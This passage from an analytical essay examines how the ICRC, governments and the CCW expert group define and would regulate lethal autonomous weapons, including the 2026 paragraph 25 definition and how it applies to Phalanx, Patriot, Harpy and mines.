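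The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording that would prohibit developing or using LAWS that are designed or used so that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" triggers them, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. A target profile is the set of characteristics, such as shape, heat or speed, that the weapon's sensors look for. The main legal reason is that a person's status can change instantly. Unlike a radar, a soldier who was a lawful target when the weapon was activated may be wounded or surrendering when it strikes. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of unlawful killing. Jenks, who thought the weapons might one day spare more civilians than soldiers do, could reasonably dispute that judgement because it concerns machines that barely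 exist.

Like Jenks's moratorium, the proposal divides weapons by whether they target people. Both would leave Phalanx and Patriot in service. Both would also permit a drone that hunts tanks, because the ICRC counts tanks as military by nature.

Jenks wanted a halt that governments could later lift, whereas the Red Cross wants a permanent prohibition. The Red Cross's wording, "designed or used", would also cover weapons that a test based on primary design could miss, such as a truck-hunting munition later reprogrammed to find people, or Kalashnikov's module if it works as reported.

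The Red Cross would also regulate the weapons that Jenks's moratorium leaves alone. It would ban any autonomous weapon whose effects its users cannot sufficiently predict or explain, even one aimed only at objects. The autonomous weapons still allowed could attack only objects that are military by nature. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. It would also limit how long, over what area and on what scale the weapons could operate, and restrict their use near civilians. Under these rules armed forces could keep Harpy, but they would have to send it on shorter flights over places without civilians, and either be able to call it off or make it destroy itself. The rules give Jenks's question about existing weapons a definite answer, which the Campaign did not have in 2016.

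Jenks had come closer to the Red Cross position in November 2015, when the abstract of his University of Oxford talk suggested narrowing "the proposed ban" to weapons used primarily against people and did not mention a moratorium. The resemblance is not evidence that he influenced anyone. The Pentagon's 2012 policy had already excluded human targets from its exemption for supervised weapons, and Human Rights Watch drew attention to that exclusion in April 2013. The Red Cross's phrase "presence, proximity or contact" dates from at least 1980, when the CCW's original protocol on mines used it to define a mine.

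## How governments used the argument and what definition they agreed

Governments have also pointed to weapons already in service when arguing against a ban, but none is known to have cited Jenks in Geneva. They had little need of his article, because the argument follows almost directly from the Pentagon's definition, which was already four years old when he published.

### Existing weapons in official arguments

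Christopher Ford made the argument at length in April 2020, when he was an assistant secretary of state. His paper, which New Paradigms Forum reproduces, lists deep-sea mines that identify enemy submarines by sound, artillery submunitions that scan the ground for the shape of a tank's turret, drones that home in on radar signals, and Phalanx. He wrote that these had "long been realities" and that "the sky hardly fell upon their adoption". He does not mention Jenks when making this argument.

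Jenks counted Phalanx as a LAWS, but Ford counted it as a weapon with an autonomous feature because it follows rules that people have programmed. Ford described a working LAWS as something yet to appear. He concluded from the older weapons that autonomy can be acceptable in the right setting, such as a tank battle in the desert or a duel between underwater vehicles. He also doubted that anyone could define LAWS well enough to ban them, or could verify a ban, since an inspector would have to understand a weapon's software to know whether a human had to approve its attacks. Jenks's moratorium would face the same inspection problem.

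In the GGE, the United States and Russia opposed a ban on nearly opposite grounds. In a 2018 working paper, the United States used examples of existing military technology to argue that autonomy could spare civilians, and urged states to encourage such innovation instead of stigmatising it. Russia had argued in 2017 that the lack of working examples was the main problem in discussing LAWS and made a ban premature. Jenks's history of the weapons supports the American argument but contradicts Russia's claim that there were no working examples.

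Britain avoided the issue through its choice of definition. Its defence ministry once required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No weapon met this requirement, so the ministry could state that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, criticise this definition, which the ministry has since softened, as designed to serve a political aim. They argue that a good definition should not settle in advance whether the thing it defines exists. Jenks made much the same complaint about campaigners who spoke of "future weapons".

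Military lawyers can approach autonomous weapons through the law of war, which already covers every weapon. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, published by the US Air Force's university, describes views ranging from a preemptive ban to applying existing law to each new system case by case. Existing weapons don't pose a problem for the case-by-case view, because it doesn't need a line between old systems and new ones. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, wrote in a 2021 paper for the think tank CNAS that American forces had already deployed weapons that could perform all the functions of an engagement autonomously.

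Jenks blamed the Campaign for describing LAWS as mostly a thing of the future, but governments and their advisers did the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) told the US Congress that the systems were "not yet in widespread development", a year after the Pentagon had reissued a definition that covers Phalanx. The Government of the Netherlands, which chaired the later talks, recalls in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that states first treated the subject "as a concern of the future".

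### Whether the Campaign stalled the talks

Jenks also blamed the Campaign for stagnation in Geneva. The CCW's parties created the GGE in the same month his article appeared, and it began work in 2017. By 2019 the GGE had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to LAWS and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding and do not define LAWS.

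In 2023, the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning draft provisions that could go into a treaty or something weaker. From 2024, the Dutch chair led the drafting of successive versions of a "rolling text", according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the Campaign's own research team. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the text fell short of the progress made during the talks but was a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

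On 21 November, the CCW's Review Conference agreed to hold further talks to develop new rules within two years but left open whether those rules would be legally binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report.

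The talks progressed slowly, partly because of problems with definitions. In February 2025, the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that states still had no single accepted definition of LAWS, only a provisional one from November 2024. Jenks could also argue that the talks moved forward once governments set slogans aside and worked on a functional definition, much as he had recommended.

But the events of late 2026 offer a partial test of his explanation. If confusion over the definition had been the main obstacle, agreeing on one should have cleared the way to a treaty. In September, 128 states accepted a definition, as the Dutch foreign minister announced in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but in November the main opponents of binding rules still opposed them. The test is imperfect because the definition is provisional and leaves a good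 deal unsettled. Turkey's conduct is clearer evidence, because it was willing to accept the definition but objected to being bound. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said hours before the September report was adopted that Turkey could join the consensus, but repeated its position that the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument.

Such objections carry weight because the GGE decides by consensus. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that one of the most prominent criticisms of the GGE is that this rule has let some participants block substantial progress. Bode (2023) examines what China, Russia and the United States do with these technologies and how they take part in the talks, and finds that their differing approaches make agreement hard, especially in a forum based on consensus. The consensus rule explains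 the record better than the Campaign's rhetoric does, because it accounts for why the large military powers could accept a text in September and still keep it from becoming a commitment to a treaty in November.

The Campaign's approach does not seem to have deterred most governments, either. Few wanted its ban in 2016, but about 100 wanted binding rules ten years later. Binding rules are a different demand because they can permit what a ban would forbid. Even so, most of the governments that Jenks thought the Campaign had led into a dead end were asking for law on the subject.

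### The definition in paragraph 25

States accepted the definition in paragraph 25 of the September report. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called it a "working characterization", so negotiators may still change it. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, analyzes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) and calls it "a mixed success".

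The definition begins with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", so the sensor, computer and gun need not share a housing. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which Sari takes to mean that the weapon could not work without them. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said that the new wording meant the same thing, but Sari is unconvinced. In a modern network, one sensor may find the target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and the arrangement can change from one attack to the next. Nobody could then say in advance exactly what the weapon includes, and states might have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon at all. This problem hardly arises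 with Phalanx, whose radars, computer and gun form a single unit.

The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The provisional version of November 2024 had "identify and/or select", so the group narrowed the definition by requiring all three functions, but widened it with the word "capable". Before the adoption, the chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its design purpose or primary function. He said the group had considered proposals based on purpose and function and had not adopted them. Ireland's delegate had warned that design wording would open a loophole. Jenks's proposed moratorium used a design test, "designed primarily", although he meant it to decide which LAWS states should halt, not which weapons are LAWS.

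The next words, "in a way that results in loss of life", came out of a dispute over the word "lethal". In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on 31 August, South Korea asked for an explicit reference to lethal force. Panama had already objected that "lethal" has no basis in the law of war, which protects civilians from injury as well as death. As a compromise, the text mentions loss of life, but under subparagraph 25(b) a system still meets the definition when someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects.

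Lundgren and Wood object that the result is far too broad. They point out that many systems designed to attack only objects are "capable of" causing death, for example when debris from an intercepted target falls on an inhabited area. They are right that the phrase excludes very little, since most military vehicles and aircraft have crews who could die in an attack. But several delegations wanted that breadth. Denmark feared that a reference to lethal force would leave out weapons that belonged in the definition. Lundgren and Wood would start from a broad definition of autonomous weapons and add terms such as "anti-personnel" for particular purposes. A government could define the scope of Jenks's moratorium in that way without denying that Phalanx is an autonomous weapon.

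Finally, the system must be able to do all this "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Under subparagraph 25(a), human involvement takes a system outside the definition only when the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". Describing the kind of target in advance is not enough. The chair gave the example of a particular formation that those people had identified, which is close to the Pentagon's example of a formation of tanks. Norway's delegate said that a convoy of enemy tanks "moving down that road" would count as such a group, but three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not.

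Ireland and others worried about this exclusion because even a correct choice of target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon travels before it strikes. Some delegations therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also decided the moment or the circumstances of the strike. China's reply, in the United Nations transcript for 1 September, resembled Jenks's argument. Its delegate said that weapons that "can be activated passively" had existed since the First World War and that their operators could never know the exact moment of engagement, so requiring them to know it would bring many old weapons into the definition. But China called those weapons "non-autonomous" and wanted to keep them out of the definition, whereas Jenks cited old weapons as proof that autonomy was already in use.

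Paragraph 25 does not exempt weapons for being old, defensive or aimed at objects. The draft in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) left room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later, so some governments may still ask for an exclusion. Governments could accept such a broad definition for now because the report does not ban every weapon it covers. Its drafts prohibited LAWS that cannot comply with the law of war and called for human judgement and control over the rest, which a navy can accept without giving up its missile defences. In August the ICRC complained that the draft did not prohibit targeting people. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the main changes the chair read out that day did not include such a prohibition.

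### Three lines applied to five weapons

The table compares the 2023 American definition with paragraph 25 and with the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. The first two define autonomous weapons, and the third would forbid some of them.

| Weapon | Autonomous under the US definition? | LAWS under paragraph 25? | Forbidden by a ban on targeting people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | Probably | No |
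| Patriot in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harpy searching an area | Probably | Yes | No |
| Anti-vehicle mine | No, the policy excludes mines | Doubtful | No, unless a person can set it off |
| Anti-personnel mine | No, the policy excludes mines | Doubtful | Doubtful, but yes if it is a LAWS |

Phalanx is probably, but not certainly, a LAWS because the definition refers to loss of life and an incoming missile has nobody aboard. But the gun can also fire at crewed aircraft, and under 25(b), the fact that a particular ship uses it only against missiles does not exclude it from the definition.

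Patriot is a clearer case, since it has killed aircrew, but it is hard to classify when its crew switches it to semi-automatic mode. The battery can still fire by itself, which is what matters by the chair's account. Yet an operator who approves a launch against a particular aircraft has arguably determined the specific target, which would exclude the system under 25(a). The definition starts from what a weapon can do, but the exclusion depends on what people did in a given attack, so the same battery may be covered in one attack and excluded in another on the same day.

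The Harpy entries assume that its crew sent it to search for a type of radar signal. If the crew sent it against a single radar they had already located, it would probably fall outside both definitions. The "probably" in the American column reflects Just Security's caution about how to classify Harpy.

Whether a mine counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether its fuse can identify and select a target. A pressure plate reacts to weight without comparing it with anything, so it is a stretch to say that it identifies anyone. The case is stronger for one of Ford's examples, an anti-tank mine that detects the sound of steel tracks. Opinion is divided even on simple mines. Lundgren and Wood say that the usual definition of autonomous weapons covers landmines, and the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, while China's remarks suggest that it would call them passive.

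The same doubt applies to the last column, because the ICRC's proposed ban covers only LAWS. Its wording otherwise fits an anti-personnel mine exactly, since a person's "contact" sets the mine off. It would not normally cover an anti-vehicle mine, unless the fuse was so sensitive that a person walking over it could trigger it. Whether the ban covers mines matters less than whether it covers a new weapon, because the CCW's protocol on mines and the Mine Ban Treaty already restrict mines specifically.
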